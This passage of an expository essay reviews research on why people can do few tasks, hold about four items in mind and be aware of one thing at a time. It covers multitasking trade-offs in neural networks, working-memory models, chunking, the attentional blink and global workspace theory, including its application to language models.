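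In simulations, the agent chose shared codes under a wide range of conditions. But Sagiv and colleagues assumed that shared codes are quicker to learn, and they chose the learning curves. Their calculation shows when the trade-off is worth making, but evidence that learners have to make it must come from trained networks and people.

### Counting the tasks a network can do together

*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the *Topological limits* paper, gives a way to calculate how many tasks a network can perform at once. The method represents each kind of input and response as a point, and each task as a line from an input to a response. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or a response, or if a third task connects the input of one to the response of the other. The network's capacity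 is the size of the largest set of tasks in which no two conflict.

Take the three tasks with colours and words, and add a fourth in which the person presses a pedal on hearing a tone.

| Pair of tasks | Conflict? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Name the colour, read the word | Yes | Both use speech |
| Read the word, press its key | Yes | Both use the code for words |
| Name the colour, press the word's key | Yes | Reading connects words to speech |
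| Press the pedal, do any of the others | No | No shared input or response, and no third task connects them |

The person can press the pedal while doing any one of the other tasks, so the capacity is two tasks at once. If the person had not learned to read aloud, it would be three, because naming colours, pressing keys and pressing the pedal would not conflict.

If the person went on to learn all nine possible tasks, connecting each of the three inputs to each of the three responses, every pair of tasks would conflict and the capacity would be one. The capacity would also be one for a system with a hundred inputs, a hundred responses and all ten thousand tasks between them.

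To check that real networks behave this way, Petri and colleagues trained 480 small ones on 4 to 30 tasks each. They treated tasks as sharing a code when their activity patterns had a correlation above 0.8. The size of the largest conflict-free set almost exactly matched the number of tasks a network could perform together with 90 percent accuracy. Each network had 100 units in its middle layer, so a lack of units is unlikely to have caused the limit. However, the researchers had fixed some connections so that tasks with the same input would use similar codes. The simulations therefore show how sharing codes limits multitasking, but not that networks would share codes without those fixed connections.

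Petri and colleagues also derived a formula for how capacity falls as overlap increases. If conflicts are random and each task conflicts with two others on average, the formula implies that a network can run at most about 61 percent of its tasks at once. This falls to 44 percent with five conflicts per task, 33 percent with ten and 23 percent with twenty. Capacity is higher when a few tasks account for most of the conflicts, because the network can leave those out and run the rest.

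These percentages apply when a person can choose the most compatible tasks, but in ordinary life the tasks a person faces depend on circumstances. Petri and colleagues therefore also estimated how many tasks from a random selection a network could perform at once, on average. The maximum number of tasks grows in proportion to the network's size if the average overlap stays the same, but the expected number from a random selection grows much more slowly.

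Part of that slow growth comes from the counting method. If a situation calls for ten tasks, a network of any size can perform at most ten. A larger network can still do more at once if its additional tasks use new inputs and responses, but additional units do little for tasks that share the same codes. The calculation also treats every conflict as all or nothing, whereas in a brain one task may interfere only slightly with another.

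### The trade-off in deep networks

*Multitasking capability versus learning efficiency in neural network architectures* found that small networks learning simple artificial tasks had to trade learning speed against the ability to perform several tasks at once. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same trade-off in a deeper network that processed images.

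Their network controlled a simulated drone over an ocean containing whales, dolphins and boats. The network received a camera image and a GPS position, and could report either a location or a type of object. Pairing each input with each output gave four tasks, and the network could attempt two at once if they used different inputs and different outputs. For example, it could identify the animal in the image while working out where a GPS position lay in the picture.

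In one experiment, Ravi and colleagues set the proportion of units that the tasks shared. Networks with more overlap learned faster but made more errors when they performed two tasks in a single pass. Even networks with no overlap in their assigned units made some errors, so shared units did not account for all the interference.

In another experiment, the networks developed their own codes, and each practised two tasks together for a set share of the time, from none to 90 percent. Although all the networks saw the same examples, those that practised tasks together more often learned more slowly, developed more distinct codes and made fewer errors when multitasking.

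These experiments extend the trade-off to more realistic tasks, but they use only four. Ravi and colleagues expect that adding tasks would produce more interference and that harder tasks would increase the benefit of sharing, so the balance could shift either way.

### What practice does to the delay

If the refractory period comes from a fixed mechanism that makes one decision at a time, practice should speed up the decisions but never let two overlap. If it comes from shared codes, enough practice doing both tasks together should separate the codes and remove the delay.

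In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues asked students to say "one", "two" or "three" for a low, medium or high tone, and to press one of three keys to show the position of a circle. The tone and the circle came at the same moment. The researchers told the students to treat the tasks as equally important and paid them bonuses for speed. In the first session with both tasks, students answered the tone 121 milliseconds later than when they did that task alone, and the circle 46 milliseconds later. After five sessions and about 2,000 trials of each task, the delays were 11 and 4 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero.

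The same students then had to give priority to the tone and always answer it first. The delay returned when the gap was short, and errors with the keys rose from 2.6 percent at the longest gap to 12 percent at the shortest. Schumacher and colleagues argue that the students were holding back the key press to follow the instructions, since they could already do both tasks together. Older experiments usually gave similar instructions, so some of the delay they found may have the same cause.

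Eleven other students practised a harder version, in which the keys no longer matched the positions. By the sixth session, five were almost as fast doing both tasks at once as doing each alone, two were moderately slower and four were still much slower. Schumacher and colleagues attribute the difference to cautious and daring ways of scheduling the tasks. But the students who slowed down more also tended to be slower at each task alone, so some of them may have learned the tasks less well.

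The choice of tasks matters too. When people responded to tones by pressing a foot pedal instead of speaking, they still performed much worse when doing both tasks at once, even after twelve sessions, and nobody did the two tasks as well together as separately.

Anderson, Taatgen and Byrne (2005), in *Learning to Achieve Perfect Timesharing*, replied that a bottleneck could remain after practice but become almost undetectable. In ACT-R, their computer model of the mind, a central stage applies one rule at a time, and each rule takes about 50 milliseconds. A beginner needs a long series of rules to follow the instructions, so the tasks delay each other. Practice merges the rules until a single rule connects each signal to its response.

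In the practised model, perceiving the circle takes about 50 milliseconds and perceiving the tone about 130. The rule for the circle therefore runs from 50 to 100 milliseconds and the rule for the tone from 130 to 180, so the two don't overlap. Hazeltine, Teague and Ivry tried to remove this difference in timing by delaying the circle or making its task harder, and people still did both tasks with very little loss. Anderson and colleagues calculated that after so much practice a bottleneck would delay responses by at most 50 milliseconds, and often by less than 10 on average, because the timing of each stage varies from trial to trial.

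People can also learn to overlap tasks more complex than simple reactions. *Simultaneous cognitive operations in working memory after dual-task practice* describes six students who updated a number and a spatial position in memory. After 24 sessions, they could do both updates together in no more time than the slower one took when the two were done in sequence. This result is harder to attribute to a lucky difference in timing, but reaction times alone still can't show whether the students used separate codes or a very brief queue.

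### Looking for separate codes in the brain

Brain imaging is a more direct test, because separate codes should produce more distinct patterns of activity. Garner and Dux (2015), in *Training conquers multitasking costs by dividing task representations in the frontoparietal-subcortical system*, scanned people before and after multitasking training. According to the University of Queensland (2015), where both worked, training made the patterns for the two tasks more distinct, and the people whose patterns separated most improved most. The patterns did not separate in a group that practised a visual-spatial task instead.

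This is good evidence for the shared-code theory, which predicted both the separation and its link with improvement. It does not rule out a bottleneck, since merging many rules into one might also change the patterns. *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity*, an imaging study of 100 people, traces at least part of the multitasking limit to communication between the putamen, deep in the brain, and the pre-supplementary motor area, a region of the cortex. The limit may therefore depend on connections between regions as well as on overlap within them.

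The theory also implies that separate codes, each serving only one task, should help little with new tasks. The benefits of practice do seem to be narrow. *Dynamic, continuous multitasking training leads to task-specific improvements* found that they did not transfer to other tasks that required people to choose actions. *Anodal tDCS applied during multitasking training leads to transferable performance gains* cites an experiment in which they did not even carry over to the same task with different responses assigned to the signals. But Anderson's merged rules would be just as specific, so narrow learning fits both theories.

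*Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* (Wards, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2024) tested the other half of the trade-off, that overlap helps people generalise. The researchers gave 178 people four days of training with either a weak electric current through the front of the head or sham stimulation. Among people who received the current on the left side during multitasking training, those whose brain activity patterns for the tasks became harder to tell apart improved more at a visual search task they had not practised.

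The trade-off predicts this, but the link is a correlation within part of the sample, and visual search was one of nine tasks in the test sessions. A stronger test would check whether, in the same people, separating the codes both improves multitasking and slows learning of a related new task.

### What more training or a larger network would change

If the limit exists only because the brain has one mechanism for choosing responses, it is an accident of the brain, and a designer could build a machine with two. If Musslick and Cohen are right, a second mechanism would not help while both tasks still relied on the same codes. The practice studies support their view but don't settle the question, because a queue of a few milliseconds would be very hard to detect.

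The trade-off between quick learning and parallel work is plausibly general, since it appears in both small and deep artificial networks, which are not limited by skull size or food supply. Nobody has proved that it applies to every possible learning system. It also does not permanently limit any particular pair of tasks, because a person or a machine can develop separate codes for them with more training.

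For a machine, the kind of training data would matter more than the amount. More examples of single tasks would mostly improve the shared codes, while examples of tasks performed together would separate the codes. Training on combinations is practical for a few important ones, but a hundred tasks make 4,950 pairs. A new task hasn't been practised alongside any other, so a system that has to start performing it quickly will depend on shared codes and have to do some tasks in turn.

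A network with more units would have room for separate codes but would not necessarily use them. Engineers could also avoid the conflict by running each task on its own copy of the network, but Ravi and colleagues point out that memory and computation would then grow with the number of tasks.

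## Holding about four items in mind

Shared codes may also limit how many things a person can keep in mind at once. Psychologists measured this limit long before anyone proposed that explanation. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) brought together three kinds of experiment in which people began to fail at around seven.

One kind tested absolute judgement, the ability to identify a stimulus with nothing to compare it with. Pollack played listeners one tone at a time and asked for the number assigned to it. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more. Their answers carried at most the usual 2.5 bits or so, enough to identify about six tones, however many tones Pollack used. Spacing the tones more widely hardly helped. Listeners who can identify five high tones, and also five low ones, still confuse them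 when all ten are in the same series.

In another kind of experiment, researchers flashed a random pattern of dots for a fifth of a second and asked people how many there were. People made no mistakes with up to five or six dots, but had to estimate larger numbers. The remaining experiments tested memory span, the longest list a person can repeat right after hearing it. For digits, the span is about seven.

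Miller asked whether a single limit lay behind all three. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven of them carry about 23. A word drawn from a list of a thousand carries about 10 bits, so if memory held a fixed amount of information, people could repeat only two or three such words. They could repeat about five. They could also repeat about nine binary digits, which carry only 9 bits. Miller concluded that absolute judgement depends on the amount of information, whereas memory span depends on the number of familiar units, which he called chunks. Counting seemed different from both, because he estimated that people's answers carried more than four bits. He suspected that the recurring seven was a coincidence.

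### From seven to four

In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) reconsidered Miller's figure. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with other chunks in use. The twelve letters "fbicbsibmirs" are only four chunks to someone who recognises FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS. People in a memory test can also form new groups or repeat the items silently, so they may recall more items than the number of chunks they hold.

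Cowan therefore looked for experiments that made grouping and rehearsal difficult. In some, people saw a large array of items too briefly to rehearse it. In others, they kept repeating a single word while they studied a list. He also looked for the point at which people suddenly became slower or less accurate as the number of items rose. The estimates from these methods clustered between three and five chunks and averaged about four.

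Few of the researchers had measured chunks directly, so Cowan had to assume that each item in these experiments was one chunk. He trusted this assumption mainly because the estimates agreed, so his argument is partly circular. Researchers still dispute how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes.

In *Dispelling the magic*, a reply to Cowan, Taatgen objected that a theory of memory should explain the limited capacity for unrelated things rather than use it as an explanation. Saying that memory has room for four items does little to explain why a person forgets the fifth.

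### Slots, a shared resource or interference

The simplest explanation is that working memory has a fixed number of slots, each of which holds one object. In a common experiment, people see several coloured squares, wait about a second, and then say whether the square at one location has changed colour. They are almost always right with up to three or four squares but much less accurate with more, as they would be if they had run out of slots. Slots can also explain why, in an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not rehearse silently recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words they had learned well.

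However, the number depends on the objects. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites an experiment by Alvarez and Cavanagh in which people could hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes. If memory had a fixed number of slots that could each hold any object, people should be able to hold as many cubes as colours.

Resource theories replace the slots with a supply of precision that people divide among the items. Each item's share shrinks as more are added, and a complicated object needs a larger share than a simple one. The best evidence is that memories become steadily less exact as the number of items rises. Someone who remembers one square may recall its exact shade, but someone who remembers five may recall only that a square was reddish. A shared resource doesn't by itself explain why the supply is so small.

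Interference theories hold that the items disrupt one another. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested what people lose when a list gets longer. In each of two experiments, twenty students saw two to eight words, one after another, in a row of frames. A question mark then appeared in one frame, and the students usually had to pick the word that had appeared there from a set of options. The options could include other words from the list and words that weren't on it.

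Students made more mistakes with longer lists, but almost all of the additional mistakes involved choosing another word from the same list. They knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one belonged. Oberauer calls the link between a word and its place a binding, and argues that working memory's limit applies to bindings rather than items.

Interference between bindings would produce this result, but so would a memory with a fixed number of slots for bindings. Oberauer analysed the choices with one model in which a binding is either intact or lost and another in which its strength varies continuously. In both models, longer lists weakened the bindings. The experiments therefore show that the bindings fail, but not whether they fail because they interfere with each other or because memory runs out of slots.

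### Why new scenes need bindings

In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that the sevens that George Miller noted have a common cause. In their theory, people can hold only a few items in mind because they describe new scenes with codes that generalise well.

Suppose a display can contain objects in 8 colours and 5 shapes at any of 16 locations. A system could have a code for each feature, or a code for each combination of colour, shape and location.

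| What the system must describe | Feature codes needed | Combination codes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one object | 8 + 5 + 16 = 29 | 8 × 5 × 16 = 640 |
| Any one object, after a ninth colour is added | 30 | 720 |

The difference grows with each added kind of feature. If the system used a separate code for each whole display of four objects, it would need about 4.7 billion codes. It could never get enough examples to learn them all, and it would have no code for a new display.

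Feature codes also help a system generalise if similar features have similar codes. An animal that has learned to avoid red berries can then be wary of orange ones. If the codes for red and orange were unrelated, it would have to learn about orange berries separately.

But feature codes do not record which features belong together, and the number of possible mix-ups rises quickly. Two objects with no features in common activate six codes, which fit four different displays, because the colours and the shapes could each be swapped. With four such objects, the twelve active codes fit 576 displays. The system has to bind each object's features together within moments, because the arrangement is new and may never recur.

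These bindings are temporary links between codes that other objects also use. To recall the colour at a location, the system activates the code for that location and follows its links. If nearby locations have similar codes, it also partly activates the links of neighbouring objects, and their colours compete with the right one. Similar colours make the competition harder to resolve. Each additional object adds competitors. Four objects form six pairs that the system has to keep distinct, and eight form 28.

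People can't use combination codes in laboratory memory tests because the tests present arbitrary new combinations, for which they have no codes. The tests also score people on whether they can tell the items apart, which is hard to do with shared codes. People can avoid confusing the items by attending to them in turn, but this takes time.

In an earlier draft, Frankland, Webb and Cohen called this problem the curse of compositionality, because it comes from composing descriptions out of reusable parts. Later versions call it the curse of generalisation, because similarity between codes adds to the confusion. In its latest abstract, *No Coincidence, George* also applies the idea to how many tasks people can perform at once, which brings it close to Musslick and Cohen's theory of multitasking.

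### What the model reproduces and what it assumes

To measure this drawback, Frankland and colleagues simulated a world with two features, each with 256 possible values. They varied the codes from ones that barely overlapped to ones that each overlapped with most of the others. One test was to pick which of two items was more similar to a third, which requires generalisation. Another was to identify one item from a set when given one of its two features.

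The system generalised best when similarity spread a moderate distance, but it identified items less well the further similarity spread. When the items' codes barely overlapped, it could transmit the full 8 bits needed to pick one item out of 256. With more overlap, it could transmit no more than about 3 bits, however many items there were. Each item's two features were already joined correctly, so similarity between codes can cause a severe limit on its own.

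Frankland and colleagues then built a network model of human performance. It represents each colour or location as a pattern of active units, based on grid cells, which are neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. For each display, the model strengthens the connections between units that are active together, which binds each colour to its location. To recall a colour, the model receives the location as input, and its units switch on and off until they settle. It then outputs the colour whose pattern is closest to the final one.

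Like people, the model is nearly perfect with three or four coloured squares and gets rapidly worse with more. The colours it recalls also become less exact as squares are added. One mechanism therefore produces both the sudden decline that is taken as evidence for slots and the gradual loss of precision that is taken as evidence for a shared resource. The same network reaches about 2.5 bits when it identifies tones, and widening their range makes little difference. It counts up to about three dots almost without error and takes longer to settle when there are more, as people take longer to answer.

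These matches are impressive for a single design, but they depend on several assumptions. Researchers have found grid-like codes for space, sounds and some abstract quantities, but Frankland and colleagues assume them for colour and number. They use measurements of human perception to set the fineness of the codes for location, colour and pitch. Between trials or conditions, they clear the bindings so that old displays do not interfere with new ones.

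The model's limit also depends on its type of network. It is a Hopfield network, which stops retrieving patterns reliably when their number exceeds a certain fraction of its units, even if the patterns are unrelated. Overlap between codes lowers that limit. A network with more units and longer codes could hold more items, so the model's figure of three or four depends partly on its size. Frankland and colleagues reply that people can't lengthen their codes at the moment a new display appears. That explains why the limit holds during an experiment, but not why evolution or learning didn't give people longer codes beforehand.

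The trade-off also requires some imprecision, though very little. If a system could compare similarities perfectly, its codes could fall off very steeply with distance, and it would both generalise and identify without error. Frankland and colleagues mistakenly left noise out of their earlier simulations, but the trade-off still appeared because the computer rounded very small numbers. When they raised the computer's precision, the effect shrank but did not disappear. They conclude that no physical machine could be precise enough to escape the trade-off. Their simulations support this only for the kinds of code and the rule for choosing that they tried.

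### The mathematics of overlapping codes

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025) derived formulas for this trade-off in *Bound by semanticity*. They consider a system in which all items within a certain distance of each other seem equally similar, and all items farther apart seem equally different. Let b be the chance that a randomly chosen item falls within that distance of another. When b is small, the items' codes hardly overlap.

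In the generalisation test, the system has to say which of two items is closer to a third, called the probe. If exactly one item is within range of the probe, the system picks it and is right. If both are in range, or neither is, it has to guess. In the identification test, the probe is the same as one of the items, and the system has to guess only if the other item is also in range. When items are spread evenly, the chances of a correct answer are

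generalisation = ½ + b − b²

identification = 1 − b/2

Generalisation is best when b is one half. At that point, the system is right 75 percent of the time in both tests. With more than two items, the chance of identifying the right one is

[1 − (1 − b)ⁿ] / nb

where n is the number of items. The formulas give these results:

| Overlap (b) | Generalisation, 2 items | Identification, 2 items | Identification, 4 items | Identification, 8 items |
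|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 59% | 95% | 86% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 88% | 68% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 47% | 25% |

When the number of items, n, is large, accuracy falls in proportion to 1/n. The average number of items the system could identify, if asked about each in turn, therefore levels off at 1/b, where b is the overlap. With an overlap of a quarter, the system would identify an average of 3.6 items out of eight, and could never average more than four, however many it was shown. That looks much like human working memory, but the formulas don't require an overlap of a quarter. The overlap that is best for generalising between two items would give a ceiling of two.

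The trade-off between generalisation and identification also depends on how similarity declines with distance. Nurisso and colleagues worked out another case, in which it declines steadily instead of stopping at a boundary. With an overlap of one half, generalisation then rises to about 80 percent and identification to about 85 percent. The system still can't maximise both, but the trade-off is less severe.

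Small networks behaved as this second version predicts. Nurisso and colleagues trained a network to judge distances between 50 points on a circle. It improved at both generalisation and identification until it reached the predicted boundary, and after that it got better at identification only by getting worse at generalisation. They also trained an image-recognition network on photographs of birds. When they rewarded it more for judging which species were closely related, it became worse at telling species apart.

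The formulas apply to both brains and computers, so they are the best mathematical support so far for a general trade-off. However, they assume the system chooses each item with a probability proportional to its similarity. A system that could detect small differences in similarity and always chose the closest match would make fewer errors. The formulas also leave out codes built from parts. Frankland's explanation of the coloured shapes depends on combining codes for colour, shape and location, and Nurisso and colleagues list such combinations as future work. Frankland, Webb and Cohen co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent check on their theory.

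### Getting round the limit by chunking

People can hold far more than four items if they learn to turn several items into one. Miller describes how Sidney Smith did this with binary digits. The sequence 101000100111001110 is too long for most people to repeat. Someone who has learned a single digit for each of the eight possible triplets can split it into 101, 000, 100, 111, 001 and 110, then easily remember it as 504716.

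Smith taught such schemes to twenty people, who studied them for five or ten minutes. All of them improved, but by less than he had expected. Miller thought they were still translating too slowly and lost part of the next group while they worked on the previous one. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was almost automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits. He could remember twelve digits from 0 to 7, so with triplets he was still holding about twelve units, each standing for three binary digits.

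*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a much longer course of training. Steve Faloon, a student and coauthor, could at first repeat about seven digits, like most people. After some 230 hours of practice over more than a year and a half, he could repeat about 80. Faloon was a keen runner and turned groups of three or four digits into race times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record time for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he often turned it into an age or a date.

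When the researchers switched him from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span fell back to about six. His knowledge of race times let him group digits into meaningful units, but it didn't help with consonants. If practice had increased his general memory capacity, he should have remembered more letters too.

The way he organised the digits also suggests that the store had stayed the same size. His groups almost always contained three or four digits. As the lists got longer, he combined the groups into clusters, and after having some trouble with five groups in a cluster, he used no more than four. He had learned to use long-term memory quickly enough to help in a test of short-term memory, much as memory athletes do when they place cards along an imagined walk.

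### Whether chunking lifts the limit or moves it

Frankland and colleagues think of a chunk as a combination code that a person learns through repeated exposure. It interferes less with other codes, but it takes time to learn and has little use for anything else. Faloon's training fits this description, since he needed hundreds of hours to increase his digit span and the gain was limited to the material he had practised.

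This account does not easily explain why people can hold only a few common words. Such words are already familiar chunks, so if familiar chunks do not interfere, people should be able to hold dozens of them. The limit probably arises because, even if a word has its own code, its place in the list does not, so the person still has to bind each word to a position. These are the bindings that Oberauer's students lost. Chunking reduces the number of new bindings, so Faloon had to keep one race time in its place instead of four digits.

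Chunking therefore lets a person pack more into each unit, but the number of unrelated units they can keep in order stays small. This counts against any theory in which working memory holds a fixed number of bits. It does not show that the limit is a trade-off, because a brain that had four slots only by an accident of wiring would also benefit from larger chunks.

A more decisive experiment would change how much the codes overlap while keeping the chunks equally familiar. If interference sets the limit, people should hold more items when the codes for the items and their positions are more distinct, whereas with four slots they should still hold about four. The results for shaded cubes may reflect interference, since the cubes look more alike than patches of different colours, but the cubes are also more complicated, so a shared resource would explain the results as well.

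The limit probably doesn't have to be four, because in both the network model and the formulas it depends on quantities a designer could change, such as the length of the codes and how much they overlap. A machine with longer and more precise codes might hold forty new items as reliably as a person holds four. The theory implies that it would still become less accurate as items were added, unless it generalised less well or took time to learn a separate code for each combination.

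## Conscious awareness of one thing at a time

People can fail to notice something right in front of them even when they are looking for it. Raymond, Shapiro and Arnell named one such failure the attentional blink in 1992. In experiments on it, people watch for two targets among letters that appear one after another in the same spot, about ten a second. They usually report the first target but often miss the second if it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds later. People who ignore the first target usually see the second, so the letters are not too fast for their eyes.

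The brain extensively processes targets that people miss. In 1996, Luck, Vogel and Shapiro used words as targets and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. A word that doesn't fit its context normally produces a characteristic wave, and words that people missed during the attentional blink produced it too. Their brains had registered the meaning of words they could not report. These people lacked conscious access, the state in which a person can report information and use it for reasoning and deliberate action.

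People can sometimes become aware of more than one item at a time. When the second target follows the first within about a tenth of a second, people often report both, though they may get the order wrong. Two letters that arrive almost together seem to enter awareness as a single event.

### Whether people experience more than they can report

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, follow the philosopher Ned Block in separating access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it. The attentional blink shows that access is narrow. The debate over whether experience is equally narrow goes back to an experiment George Sperling published in 1960.

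Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. They could name only four or five of the twelve, although they said they had seen more. When he played a high, middle or low tone just after the letters vanished to tell them which row to report, they could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know beforehand which row it would be, they must have had about three letters available in every row, or nine in all. A tone played a second later hardly helped, because most of the letters had faded from memory.

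Block argues that experience overflows access, because people experience the shapes of nearly all twelve letters but can move only about four into the store from which they report. The participants' own descriptions support this. The tone also helped, so the visual system must have kept the letters briefly. But that does not show that people experienced them, since the words missed in the attentional blink also left traces in the brain.

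Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher argued in 2016 that people have access to the whole scene, but to most of it only as a summary. At a glance, people can judge the average size of a group of circles without being able to describe any one of them. Someone looking at Sperling's display might see four letters clearly and the rest only as "more letters". In 2009, de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider put malformed letters in the rows that people did not have to report, and people often mistook them for real letters. Cohen and Dennett had also objected that no experiment could confirm an experience that a person could neither report nor use, since every test depends on something the person does.

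Block can reply that people may have experienced the malformed letters in detail but failed to attend to or remember them. Counting more reports is unlikely to settle this. Both sides accept, however, that people can identify only a few of the letters unless a cue comes in time, so the dispute doesn't affect the conclusion that access is narrow. The summaries do make capacity harder to measure, because a single impression can cover a hundred objects.

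### A competition with one winner

Global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in 1988, is one explanation of why conscious access is narrow. It describes the mind as a collection of specialised processes that work in parallel, such as recognising faces, parsing sentences and keeping the body balanced. Their results compete for entry to a shared workspace. The winning result goes out to all the other processes, and the person can then talk about it, remember it or act on it. LIDA, the computer model that Sotala adapted to have several streams of attention, is based on this theory.

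The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory's account of the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they describe the workspace as a bottleneck that limits attention to one representation at a time. They use this limit to explain why people doing two tasks respond late to the second, and why people absorbed in one task may not see someone walk past in a gorilla suit.

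Content appears to enter the workspace suddenly. About a quarter of a second after a person sees something, activity may abruptly grow, spread to the prefrontal cortex and many other regions, and sustain itself. Researchers call this ignition. A stimulus just too weak to reach awareness produces a small local response that soon fades. A stimulus exactly at the threshold produces the large response on some trials and the small one on others, with little in between. According to the theory, the neurons that carry the winning content also inhibit the rest of the workspace.

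This may explain how the brain restricts itself to one train of thought, a question that Zheng and Meister left open. It does not explain why. If inhibition were the only obstacle, weaker inhibition might allow a second thought without any drawback.

The theory also has to fit the evidence that people can hold about four items in mind. One representation might contain several parts, as the image of a face contains eyes and a mouth. Or the brain might store some items outside the workspace, in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, and bring them back when needed. In that case, the limit on conscious awareness and the limit on how many items people can hold in mind could have different causes.

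One reason to limit consciousness to one thing at a time is consistency. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and the person's experience alternates between them. An animal that has to act on what it sees is better off with one coherent picture than with two incompatible ones. But the need for consistency explains only why contradictory contents are kept apart. People also can't multiply 17 by 24 while planning dinner, even though the two tasks don't contradict each other.

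### Broadcasting without a competition

A workspace could in principle broadcast everything that reached it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built small language models that allow a partial test of this idea. Each model has four modules that can communicate only through a workspace. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model needs the first module to send the holder's name to the second.

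He and Wu checked whether the second module used this message by replacing it with one from a different story. For example, in the original story Jeff might have the football and be in the room while Bill is in the hospital, and in the other story Bill might have the football and be in the kitchen. A module that ignored the new message would answer "room", and one that only passed on an answer worked out elsewhere would answer "kitchen". In 97 percent of such cases, the models gave the answer that corresponds to "hospital", which they could reach only by combining the name in the message with the second module's own record of where that person was.

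The modules' messages normally compete for entry to the workspace. Each model learns how much weight to give them, and the workspace broadcasts the weighted mixture. In four further models, He and Wu gave every message the same fixed weight, and the modules still used the broadcast in the same way, so broadcasting does not require this competition.

However, each question needed only one fact to pass between modules, so the experiment does not show that a workspace can carry several unrelated thoughts. If one module sent "Bill" for a question about the football and another sent "Jeff" for a question about an apple, the receiver would get a mixture of the two names, with nothing to show which went with which object. People have the same difficulty binding colours to shapes.

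A designer could avoid the mixture by giving each message its own labelled slot. There would still be selection, but each module would receive all the messages and pick out the ones it needed. Different modules could then work on different contents at the same time. Attention in a language model works roughly like this.

The drawback is that 100 modules make 10,000 comparisons if each has to examine messages from all 100. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2022), Goyal and colleagues proposed reducing this number by having modules compete to write to a few shared slots, which they all then read. With eight slots, 100 modules need 800 comparisons for writing and 800 for reading. He and Wu list this among several workspace designs that have helped networks coordinate and generalise.

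A narrow workspace can therefore save computation, which helps explain why a workspace might be small but gives less reason for it to hold only one item. With sixteen slots, it would need 3,200 comparisons, still less than a third of the full number.

### Whether symbols force thought into single file

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, gives a reason for the bottleneck that does not depend on saving computation. Yang, a neuroscientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, distinguishes two ways the brain represents the world. One uses continuous quantities and handles perception and movement. The other uses symbols, which are discrete categories that people can combine by rules.

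Continuous and symbolic processing make different mistakes. Someone who estimates 3.2 + 4.9 by feel will give answers scattered around 8.1. Someone who calculates it may get 7.1 by forgetting to carry, or 81 by losing the decimal point, but will hardly ever get 5.1. In Yang's theory, conscious access is the translation of continuous activity into symbols, and of symbols back into continuous activity when a person imagines something.

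Continuous processing can run in parallel because each part of the brain works on its own kind of signal. A person can walk, listen to music and look around at once, but cannot consciously solve two simple mathematical problems at the same time. Yang attributes this limit to the use of symbols. The symbol for a dog, for example, must mean the same thing whether the person sees the dog, hears it or reads the word. Symbols from all the senses therefore converge on a common pathway, which can combine them in only one operation at a time. Yang concludes that the bottleneck is a "constitutive" feature of symbolic thought in the human brain, not an incidental flaw to engineer away.

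The weak step in Yang's argument is from a shared meaning to a single pathway. Ten translators can use the same dictionary to work on ten letters at once if each has a copy. The argument needs a reason why the brain could not have several copies of the machinery that combines symbols.

A plausible reason people can think consciously about only one thing at a time is that the brain has no quick way to copy what one neural circuit has learned to another. This learning is stored in the strengths of the circuit's connections, so a second pathway would have to learn the symbols and their combinations for itself, and keep up with the first as the person learned new ones. A computer can copy a trained network exactly, so if this explanation is right, the limit is a trade-off for brains that machines can avoid.

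Zheng and Meister found no scarce neural resource behind the limit. That is compatible with this explanation, because spare neurons alone would not supply a trained second pathway. But it counts against Yang if the only obstacle is the need for a common format, because a brain with spare neurons could have grown two pathways that used the same format.

Yang makes five predictions about brain activity, but a brain that translated several things at once could satisfy all of them, so they test the translation and not the bottleneck. One prediction is that when a person becomes aware of something, brain patterns for members of the same category should become more alike, and that this change should be stronger on trials where the person reports the stimulus.

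Stronger evidence against the bottleneck would come from people who could carry out two unrelated calculations at once, each with its own intermediate results, without switching between them. The students who learned to update a number and a spatial position together came close to doing this. Yang could answer that practice had made one of the updates automatic, so that it no longer needed symbols, and the theory describes symbolic thought only as "predominantly" serial. The theory would be testable on this point only if it specified in advance which operations count as symbolic after practice. Recordings that showed two such operations overlapping in the brain would then be hard to reconcile with the theory.

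### Machines with a workspace

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply global workspace theory to language agents, programs that combine a language model with other components so that it can pursue goals. They argue that existing agents come close to meeting the theory's conditions and that simple design changes would let them meet those conditions fully. This means that engineers could give a machine a narrow workspace, but not that the machine would work worse with a wide one.

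A machine may also have a workspace and not use it. He and Wu trained two models in which one module could read all the facts, so it didn't need information from the others. Both models answered every test question correctly. When the researchers cut off everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still right.

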